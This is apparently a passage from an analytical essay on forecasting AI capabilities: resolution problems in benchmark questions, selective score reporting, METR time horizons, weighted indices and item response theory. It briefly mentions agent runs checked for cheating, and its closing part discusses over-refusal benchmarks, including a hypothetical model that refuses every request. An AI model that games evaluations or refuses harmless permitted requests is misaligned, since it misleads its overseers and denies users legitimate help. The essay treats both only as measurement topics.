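Metaculus has apparently neither resolved the question nor changed its conditions in response to the run. The newest copy of its list of AI questions shows no result for question 3479, although other questions on the same page are marked as resolved. The copy dates from between 26 July and 26 October 2026, so it may be older than Krug's post.

In that copy, the median had moved ten months earlier since June, to September 2027, and the median for the harder question had moved more than two years earlier, to November 2030. The harder question doesn't include the Atari game, so forecasters had probably become more optimistic about AI in general.

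The lower quartile for question 3479 was 23 September 2026. If the copy is from October, forecasters were giving a 25% probability to dates that had already passed. Some of that probability may come from old forecasts, but it could also be reasonable, because the question resolves to the date of the first public report of the successful system and its capabilities. A panel that accepted GPT-6 Astra in 2027 could still choose a date in September 2026.

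## 2025: forecasting scores that laboratories may not report

Question 3479 is still open after almost seven years, so nobody can yet compare its forecasts with an outcome. A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, gives a quicker check. It asked people to predict, about a year ahead, the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025, as well as OpenAI's risk ratings, AI companies' revenue and public concern about AI. Each benchmark had its own question instead of being part of a composite, but these questions shared a weakness with a composite's components, because somebody had to run each test and publish the result.

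### Forecasts and outcomes

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI, which later analysed the results, describes the respondents as fairly junior and unusually bullish. Half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

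The five benchmarks were:

- RE-Bench, seven open-ended machine-learning problems, on which 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 that of an expert's reference solution
- SWE-bench Verified, the programming test that OpenAI later abandoned
- Cybench, 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions
- OSWorld, everyday computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document
- FrontierMath, several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems

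About 130 to 150 people per benchmark also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome.

| Benchmark | Best score given at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
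| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

These forecasts were good for a year in which most of the scores rose sharply, and their ranges were about the right width.

The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 24%, already above the median forecast of those who had answered before the announcement. People who answered afterwards gave higher forecasts, which turned out somewhat too high. The 40% in the table combines this larger group with the earlier one, whose forecasts were far too low.

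The forecasters were too optimistic about scores on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI found this puzzling and doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, since it estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. OpenAI's audit later found that 16% were, so a model would have had to solve some faulty problems to score 88%.

### What counted as an outcome

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that worked on the survey, made the rulings. He stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Several of the outcomes he used were less certain than they appear in the table.

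The RE-Bench question was about the best score on the original seven tasks, but the 1.13 was the average score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of them. Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if anyone had evaluated them. If Gemini had made no progress on the two missing tasks, its average over seven would have been 0.81. Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, a market on the same question, grouped the answers into bands 0.2 wide. Gemini's seven-task average would have stayed in the band from 1.0 to 1.2 only if it averaged between about 0.68 and 1.38 on the two missing tasks. It could plausibly have done so, but nobody measured its performance on them.

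Cybench had a similar but smaller gap. Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* specifies the original 40 tasks, as the survey did. Ajeya Cotra, reviewing her forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence, noted that Anthropic had rebuilt only 39 of the tasks and that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32. The omission hardly affected the score, which would have been 80% or 82.5% with the fortieth task instead of 82%.

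A mistake in the survey's baseline score probably mattered more. The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%. Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points, which from the correct baseline would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

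Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld outcome as 66.3%, then corrected it to 72.6%. The correction moved the best AI score from below the human score of 72.4% to just above it, but the comparison is weak because the test had changed. A major update in July 2025 altered most of the tasks, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. The share of forecast ranges that contained the outcome may still be based on the lower figure.

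A bigger change affected the questions about OpenAI's risk ratings when OpenAI replaced its whole rating scheme in April. Under the old scheme, OpenAI rated its models from low to critical in four areas, and respondents gave the probability that each rating would rise by the end of 2025.

| Risk area | Rise in question | Median probability | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
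| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | No answer |

OpenAI's models had reached the medium level for cybersecurity and autonomy before April, so those two questions could still be resolved. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected the other two to resolve as ambiguous. The weapons question eventually resolved as Yes, apparently because the new scheme had a similar category for biological and chemical risks and GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old standard. The new scheme had no category for persuasion, so OpenAI no longer rated models on it, though they may well have become more persuasive in 2025. If the survey had asked a single question about whether all four ratings would rise, the removal of persuasion would have made that question impossible to answer.

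### The arithmetic of reporting

If C stands for a system having the ability by the deadline and R for someone publishing a measurement of it, then

P(yes) = P(C) × P(R given C)

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the ability will exist and, if it does, a 60% chance that someone will measure it and publish the result in time. The question then has a 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% chance of resolving as Yes. Anyone who reads that as a forecast of the ability itself will put its chance at 48% instead of 80%.

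A No resolution is also weak evidence in this case that the ability does not exist. The probability that the ability exists but goes unreported is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the probability that the question resolves as No is 0.52. If the question resolves as No, the chance that the ability exists is 0.32/0.52, or 62%.

When a question requires a model to pass every test, the chance of getting all the results depends heavily on who reports them. If four unrelated teams each have a 0.6 chance of publishing one result, the chance of getting all four is 0.6⁴, or 13%. If one company decides to run all four tests on its new model, the chance could stay close to 0.6. Getting all the results for Question 3479 probably depends on a company or an enthusiast deciding to run every test.

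The right forecast depends on whether a missing result counts as No or annuls the question, with all bets refunded. In late 2025, Nikola, a forum user who works at METR, asked colleagues to predict the length of tasks that AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% probability to more than 16 hours, assuming that METR reported a comparable figure, but they put the chance of getting such a figure at only about 60%. The forecast for more than 16 hours should therefore be 41% (0.68 × 0.6) if a missing figure counts as No, and 68% if it annuls the question.

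Even then, the reporting can bias the result. In the earlier example, the ability had a 0.8 chance of existing. If evaluators would publish a clear result 90% of the time when systems lacked the ability but only 60% of the time when they had it, a Yes has probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and a published No has probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Among questions that aren't annulled, the share resolving as Yes is then 0.48/0.66, or 73%, below the true 80%. METR was in roughly this position, because its colleagues' doubts came from a shortage of long tasks, which would make it harder to publish a number as AI improved.

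### Why missing scores are not a random sample

Statisticians distinguish between data missing by chance and data missing for reasons that depend on the missing values. If laboratories lost a tenth of their results in random computer failures, forecasters could mostly ignore the gaps. But laboratories choose which tests to run and which results to report, and their reasons are connected with the scores.

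Laboratories stop reporting saturated tests because these no longer make a new model look better than the old one. This can be a problem for a forecasting question because, as with WinoGrande, the reports may stop at about the point where systems would start to pass.

Other scores are missing because evaluations are expensive. METR's usual evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, six for each task, and people then check the suspicious runs for cheating. METR gives priority to models whose autonomy might be dangerous.

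Poor results are the hardest omissions to document, because outsiders seldom learn of scores that a company withholds. Companies' charts do tend to favor their own models, though. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, calls the charts for OpenAI's November 2026 launch "as always somewhat selected". An unreported poor score doesn't affect a question about the highest published score, because it wouldn't have been the highest, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how well one model performs across many tests.

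Companies also withhold results that are valuable to competitors. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. A forecasting question about those conclusions could therefore be resolved, while one about the underlying measurements might not be.

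Many Cybench respondents expected laboratories to withhold a high score because it would suggest a capacity for cyberattacks and bring unwelcome scrutiny. That was a sensible reason to lower a forecast. Someone who expected the best system to reach 80%, but saw only a 40% chance that anyone would publish that score, should have put the median well below 80%, near the scores that were already public. But Anthropic published its result, and the outcome was 20 points above the median forecast. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations and thinks respondents overestimated the companies' reluctance to publish. It also found that many hadn't extrapolated the existing trend, so the expectation of secrecy explains only part of the error.

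One wrong guess about one company suggests estimating the chance of publication separately for each test. A company that wants to be seen checking for risks may be willing to publish an alarming score. This single case doesn't show that laboratories are generally open about dangerous abilities.

### One model with two scores

A published score may not settle a forecasting question that doesn't specify how to run the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

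With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The other harness, the "Provider Adapter", uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the record when a game gets long.

The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. This turns out to explain very little of the gap:

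| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A forecaster would have to know the reasoning setting as well for runs with the standard harness, but the setting hardly matters with the adapter. The adapted runs were also cheaper. The best one cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 with the standard harness.

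Both scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms and the adapter to see what a model can do with tools designed for it, and it now publishes both scores. But a question such as "Will an AI score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026?" resolves as Yes with the adapter score and stays open with the standard one. The scores still differed in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapter.

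The 2025 survey had rules for some of these choices. An AI system's computing power could cost no more than a person's wages for the same work. On RE-Bench, the system could make many attempts and keep the best, because the human experts could also see their scores as they worked. On SWE-bench Verified, it got one attempt, because a programmer fixing a real bug can't see the hidden checks. The organisers therefore rejected o3's reported 71.7%, which they said was the best of five attempts. Epoch AI's later table still lists 71.7% as the score after o3's announcement.

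Scores also depend on who runs the test. The 24% for o3 on FrontierMath came from OpenAI, while Epoch AI's highest score for the model was about 18.7%. The survey's final 40.7% came from Epoch AI, so a forecaster who extrapolated from 24% was mixing two measurements and would have tended to predict too high a score.

Companies' own comparisons can have the same problem. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra was 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered only 113, because a fallback model had handled the other nine. If Fable had averaged 60% on its 113 tasks, full marks on those nine would have raised its score to 63%. The three extra points wouldn't have closed the gap with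 Astra, but they could decide a forecasting question with a pass mark of 62%.

### When the best systems outgrow the test

METR's time horizons raise a different difficulty. METR publishes the results, but its tasks have become too easy to measure the best systems accurately.

METR times skilled people on software tasks, has an AI agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. In a simple form, the probability that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t is

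p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. It is a measure of difficulty, not of how long the agent works, and agents are usually much faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than h to locate it. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the mix of tasks a model can and can't do brackets its ability. If the model solves nearly everything, the curve could cross 50% almost anywhere beyond the longest tasks. With b = 1, for example, a model with a 12-hour horizon should solve 43% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a 66-hour horizon should solve 80%. With only ten such tasks, the difference is about four successes, and a few faulty tasks or lucky runs could hide much of it.

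Those two horizons come from METR's February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, according to Cotra's later post on Planned Obsolescence. For some of the long tasks, METR had to estimate the human time instead of measuring it. If horizons double every four months, the interval covers more than a year of progress.

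The estimates had never been very exact. For the previous Claude model, Opus 4.5, METR (2026) gave an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and stressed that the error bars should be taken seriously. In 2026, the upper end of the interval moved far beyond the length of almost all the tasks. In May, METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

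Many forecasts for 2026 depend on this series. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls it the best single piece of evidence for predicting when AI will automate coding, despite its flaws. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January that the longest 50% horizon reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. Her 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to measure precisely, but probably about 40 hours. Within weeks, the result for Opus 4.6 made this forecast look much too cautious, and she now guessed more than 100 hours, "if we could measure this". METR was probably less likely to be able to confirm the new forecast than the old one.

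Question writers have dealt with the risk in different ways. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* allows for annulment if METR stops publishing a comparable headline figure. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, copied from AI Digest's next survey, accepts a comparable successor to the task suite and leaves the final judgement to Lifland. It takes the models that set a record in the preceding 12 months, fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons against time, and calculates

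doubling time = ln 2 / slope

One trader pointed out that if METR never published another measurement, this question would still have an answer. It would be 3.7 months, based on seven models released before Opus 4.6. The rule keeps the question from being annulled, but the answer might contain no information about 2026.

The psychologist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that people were making too much of the ceiling. He pointed out that the tasks are too easy only if one is content with 50% success, and that there is plenty of room left at 80% or 95%. This is useful for forecasting because METR has many more tasks at the lengths that matter for the 80% standard. In the formula with b = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of three hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and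 Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* used the 80% standard in a survey that began in April 2026, when the best model stood at 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, both well within the measurable range.

Raising the standard further eventually stops helping. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could spoil the result. The 80% standard also only postpones the problem if horizons keep doubling every few months.

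METR published its latest position on 20 November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

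It also adds work that a program can't mark. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these leave more room for improvement, but a forecaster has to predict the judges' opinions as well as the models' abilities. The longer software tasks are easier to use in a question, though they change what the number means. When Cotra made her 24-hour forecast, she expected METR to need new tasks, so the figure that settles it will probably be based on a different mix of tasks from the trend she extrapolated.

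## 2025 and 2026: weighted indices instead of pass-every-test questions

A pass-every-test question can stay open for years because one result is missing, as question 3479 has. A weighted index adds the component scores into one total, so no single test can block the milestone. Its designers have to decide how much each test counts, either by judgement or by estimating weights from the scores of many AI systems.

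### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents an index with chosen weights. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an AI Frontiers article by some of the same people, explains that vague definitions make forecasts hard to compare and offers this definition as a common starting point.

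The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
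| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability has parts with unequal weights. Recognising speech is worth 4% of the total, calculus 2% and planning 1%.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks, with examples, instead of a fixed set of questions. Anyone can check a system against the list with the best tests available at the time, so the definition still applies after a particular test is retired. The drawback, which they accept, is that two graders can reach different totals, so a forecasting question that used the score would have to name the grader.

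In this framework, only a score of 100% counts as AGI, so "When will an AI score 100%?" is a pass-every-test question. The weights don't affect the answer, because a system scores 100% only if it does every task that has a nonzero weight. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the standard as parity across the whole profile. The weights do matter for any lower threshold and for people who use the total to measure progress.

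The total can mislead a forecaster who extrapolates it. It rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a straight line through the two scores reaches 100% around the start of 2029. But three of the abilities (storing memories, retrieving them and speed) didn't improve. If those three stayed at the same level while all the others reached their maximum, the total would stop at 77%. Both models are now well behind the best, so the current profile may look quite different, but it is still worth checking for abilities that aren't improving.

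### The case for equal weights and the case against

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth. Equal weights are also easy to explain, and they make it harder to adjust the index to favour a particular company or date. Unequal weights, such as counting vision twice as much as reasoning, would need a justification, and there may not be a good one.

The choice of weights affects the level of the score more than the order of the models. If knowledge, reading and mathematics each counted double, GPT-5 would score 66% and GPT-4 35%. If the three memory abilities counted double instead, the scores would be 50% and 25%. A forecasting question with a threshold of 60% would therefore have resolved under the first set of weights but not the second.

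Equal weights are also less neutral than they look, because they depend on how someone divided up the abilities. Memory accounts for three of the ten, so it gets 30% of the total weight. Merging those three into one and weighting the resulting eight abilities equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 65%. *Definitional alignment* argues that psychologists developed the theory of human abilities independently of AI, but people chose the adapted tests and weights specifically for judging AI and should disclose those choices.

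Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that the total can hide a serious failure. For example, a system with a kind of amnesia, unable to store memories, could still score 90%. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

An index can also weight forecasts instead of test scores. *Future Indices* (2020), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, proposed weighting forecasting questions. If three questions about AI have probabilities of 80%, 40% and 20%, and the first gets half of the weight and the others a quarter each, the index is 55. The 55 is not the probability of any outcome (if the three events are independent, the chance that all of them happen is about 6%), so the index is mainly useful for seeing whether expectations rise or fall. Its advantage over a composite question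 is that each part resolves separately, so if one test disappears, the other two questions still resolve.

### Two systems and several rules

Suppose that system A scores 95, 92, 90 and 20 on four tests, while system B scores 80, 80, 80 and 75. These are the results under different rules:

| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight mean | 74.25 | 78.75 |
| Geometric mean | 63 | 79 |
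| Harmonic mean | 48 | 79 |
| Lowest score | 20 | 75 |
| At least 75 on every test | Fails | Passes |
| At least 75 on three of the four | Passes | Passes |
| Equal-weight mean without the fourth test | 92.3 | 80 |

B leads slightly on the ordinary mean. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, is much lower than the ordinary mean for A because of its 20, but about the same for B. The harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the scores and then inverts the result, lowers A even further.

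If the fourth test is retired, A goes from 4.5 points behind to more than 12 points ahead. A also leads if the test is kept but has less than about 18% of the total weight, with the rest split equally among the other three. Whether A or B is more advanced therefore depends on how much the fourth test matters, and we can't determine that from the scores. A may be useless as an employee if the test measures long-term memory, but most employers wouldn't care about a weakness in musical judgement.

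Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the ordinary mean because it lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. Fourati proposes a family of means with an adjustable exponent p. For scores s₁ to sₙ,

Mₚ = [ (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n ]^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p falls further, it approaches the lowest score. A threshold on the lowest score is the same as a pass-every-test question with one pass mark for all the tests, so weighted-index questions and pass-every-test questions are opposite ends of one range.

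Fourati applied these means to a version of the ten ability scores that gave GPT-5 58% instead of 57%. GPT-5's geometric mean was 16% and its harmonic mean was 0%. Both means were 0% for GPT-4. Fourati then averaged the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gave GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

The 16% is not very meaningful. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with about a millionth of full marks. Replacing them with 1% of full marks would raise GPT-5's geometric mean to about 39%. The result therefore depends mostly on how close to zero we think GPT-5's memory storage is, and nobody measured that to within a millionth. If storage rose to 30%, the ordinary mean would gain only three points, but the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

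The grouping of tests matters here too. GPT-5 gets 70% for reasoning about new problems with the ordinary weighted mean of the parts, but 19% with the weighted geometric mean, because it scored zero on one small part. If the tests are divided into enough parts, almost any system will score zero on at least one of them.

Fourati points out that the stricter scores of 24% and 7% are close to the models' scores on some hard reasoning tests. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on a difficult collection of language tasks. This similarity is weak support for a strict mean, because the makers of a test can raise or lower scores by choosing easier or harder problems. The better argument is that some abilities are necessary for most work.

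### Estimating difficulty and capability together

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to build an index entirely from published scores, without weights chosen by people. Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of its researchers took part. Epoch AI uses the method to maintain its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 41 benchmarks at the time of Epoch's overview.

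The method gives each AI model m one number, its capability C. Each benchmark b gets two numbers, a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, while a much weaker model scores close to 0% and a much stronger one close to 100%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises with capability. It is steep when the benchmark's questions are about equally hard and shallow when they range from easy to hard.

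The fitting works in these steps:

1. Collect the published scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks.
2. Set every capability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1.
3. Use the formula to predict each score, and square the difference between the prediction and the real score.
4. Adjust all the numbers together until the sum of the squares is as small as possible. A small penalty on large values stops the estimates from becoming extreme when there is little data.
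5. Fix the scale.

The last step is necessary because many sets of numbers fit equally well. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, the pronoun test in question 3479, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The published index has no maximum and uses more convenient numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

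The benchmarks don't count equally, even though nobody sets their weights. A small change in a model's capability changes its expected score by α × s × (1 − s) per unit of capability, where α is the benchmark's slope and s is the expected score as a fraction. With a slope of 1, that is 0.25 at a score of 50% and about 0.05 at 95%. An unexpectedly good result on a test where the model was expected to score 50% therefore raises its estimated capability about five times as much as an equally surprising result on a nearly saturated test. Saturated tests lose their influence on the best models' estimates without having to be removed, but still influence the estimates for weaker models.

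### Placing a model that has few scores

The method can compare models that have no benchmarks in common. Suppose that one benchmark has a difficulty of 0, another has a difficulty of 3, and both have slopes of 1. If model X's only score is 88% on the easier benchmark and model Y's only score is 27% on the harder one, both models have a capability of 2, even though X's average score is much higher.

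The estimates of the benchmarks' difficulties come from models that took both tests. If a third model scores 95% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one, its capability is about 3, and so is the difficulty of the hard benchmark. In practice, estimating the difficulties requires several such models, because the slopes are also unknown and any one model may be unusually good at one of the tests.

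This overlap is essential because only 19% of the 6,802 possible pairs of 179 models and 38 benchmarks had a score. Ho and colleagues excluded models with three or fewer results, and Epoch AI likewise requires at least four to include a model in the index.

This tolerance is valuable for a forecasting question. If a laboratory doesn't report one component score, an ordinary weighted total is incomplete, but the index can use the results that exist. A developer could exploit this by publishing only flattering scores. Epoch AI reduces this risk by running many tests itself and by using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether they are good or bad.

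### How well one number predicts the rest

The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's abilities. Ho and colleagues say this isn't true, but made the assumption for simplicity. Still, the formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40.

The errors differ by developer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Ho and colleagues cite a separate analysis of almost the same data, which found that a second number would capture much of this difference. This number measures "Claudiness", a combination of strong programming with weaker vision and mathematics.

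Forecasters can also use the index to estimate unreported scores. No leading model of 2025 or 2026 seems to have a published WinoGrande result, but the formula gives 93% for GPT-5, which has a capability of 2.65. That is above question 3479's pass mark of 90%. The formula gives 83% for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude 3 Opus, and their real scores were 87.5% and 88.5%. These errors are large enough to matter near a pass mark, though both models scored higher than the formula predicts. Administrators would still need a real result, but a forecaster can be fairly confident about what it would be.

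Forecasters can also use the index to predict future scores. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 3.5 and a slope of 2, GPT-5 would score 15%. If capability kept rising at 0.55 units a year, the best score would be 35% after one year, 62% after two and 83% after three. Extending a straight line through the first two scores would predict only 75% after three years, while repeating the second year's gain would predict 89%.

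Such a forecast is accurate only if the trend continues. One made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low a year later, because companies began training models to reason at length before answering. The difficulty of a new benchmark is also hard to estimate when nearly every model scores close to zero on it. Ho and colleagues think their method tends to overestimate the difficulty in such cases, which would lead a forecaster who relies on it to predict success too late.

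A threshold on the index itself is harder to interpret. An index of 142 doesn't correspond to any particular skill. According to Epoch AI, a version of GPT-5 mini with that value scored 78% on a mock school olympiad paper and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath. A model's index may also change slightly later, even if its own scores don't, because Epoch AI refits all the values whenever it adds data. The fixed points at 130 and 150 may change too. If a question asks when a model will first reach 160, and new results for other models raise one from 159.8 to 160.1, the answer depends on which edition of the index the question uses.

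### Splitting one test in two

Ho and colleagues warn that their method is arbitrary in one respect. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering both gives it about twice as much weight, without adding any questions or answers.

This happens because the fitting uses each model's average score on a benchmark, not its answers to individual questions. The general-knowledge exam MMLU has about 16,000 questions, but a model's average on it counts as one score. If MMLU were split in two, a model that does unexpectedly well on it would contribute two squared differences to the sum instead of one.

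An ordinary mean has the same defect. In the earlier example, B leads A by 78.75 to 74.25. If the organisers split the first test into three similar parts and weight the resulting six tests equally, A leads by 81.2 to 79.2. This can happen without anyone cheating, because companies publish many programming and mathematics benchmarks and few tests of long-term memory. An index that collects whatever is available will therefore mostly reflect the popular subjects. Ho and colleagues suspect that their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

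Item response theory avoids the problem by working with individual questions. It is a family of statistical models, long used in school and university testing, that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. Splitting a test into two files doesn't change the estimates, because the questions are the same. But many laboratories publish only total scores, which is why Ho and colleagues used averages. Even with individual questions, a subject with thousands of questions will outweigh one with fifty unless somebody corrects for it.

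### Simple averages with missing scores

Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, used simulations to find out when a plain average puts systems in the wrong order. Kang invented systems with known abilities and tests with known difficulties, generated successes and failures from them, and hid some of the results. Kang then ranked the systems in two ways, by their average on the remaining results and by item response theory, and compared each ranking with the true order using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

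| Simulated setting | Results available | Gap between easiest and hardest test | Plain average | Item response theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language tests | 100% | 1.61 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drug trials | 65% | 2.50 | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Self-driving cars | 60% | 2.50 | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Cybersecurity products | 67% | 3.50 | 0.809 | 1.000 |

The plain average ranked systems perfectly when results were complete. It misranked them when some had faced mostly easy tests and others mostly hard ones. In the cybersecurity setting, it put the third-best product first because that product had faced easier attacks than its rivals.

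A larger experiment covered 150 combinations, with up to 70% of results missing and difficulty gaps from 0.5 to 5. The plain average's correlation fell as low as 0.24 when the missing results depended on difficulty, and 0.77 when they were missing at random. The correlation for item response theory never fell below 0.993.

These figures overstate how well item response theory works, since Kang generated the data from the same formula that the method assumes. Real models have uneven strengths, as the Claude and Gemini results show, so no method would do this well on real scores. Kang also guaranteed some overlap by giving every system at least two tests and every test at least three systems. The failure of the plain average is more believable, because an average over different tests depends on which tests they are, whatever the exact formula behind the scores.

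AI benchmarks resemble the bad case because laboratories stop running easy tests once their models saturate them, so old models have scores mainly on easy tests and new models on hard ones. Ho and colleagues collected only 19% of the possible results, and a plain average of those scores would be almost useless for comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2025. In the two-system example, A's developer could choose not to publish its score of 20, and A would then lead on the average of published scores by 92.3 to 78.75.

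A composite question with four tests can avoid all this by requiring a score on each one. The plain average is then safe to use, but the question again can't be resolved until all four results are available.

### Tests that point in opposite directions

Averages can also fail when no scores are missing. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, examined eight safety benchmarks with 192 language models. Some, such as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, reward a model for refusing harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard rewards it for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on the refusal benchmarks tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77.

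Two models that behave in opposite ways can have the same average score. A model that refuses everything scores 100 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, while a model that refuses nothing scores 0 and 100, so both average 50.

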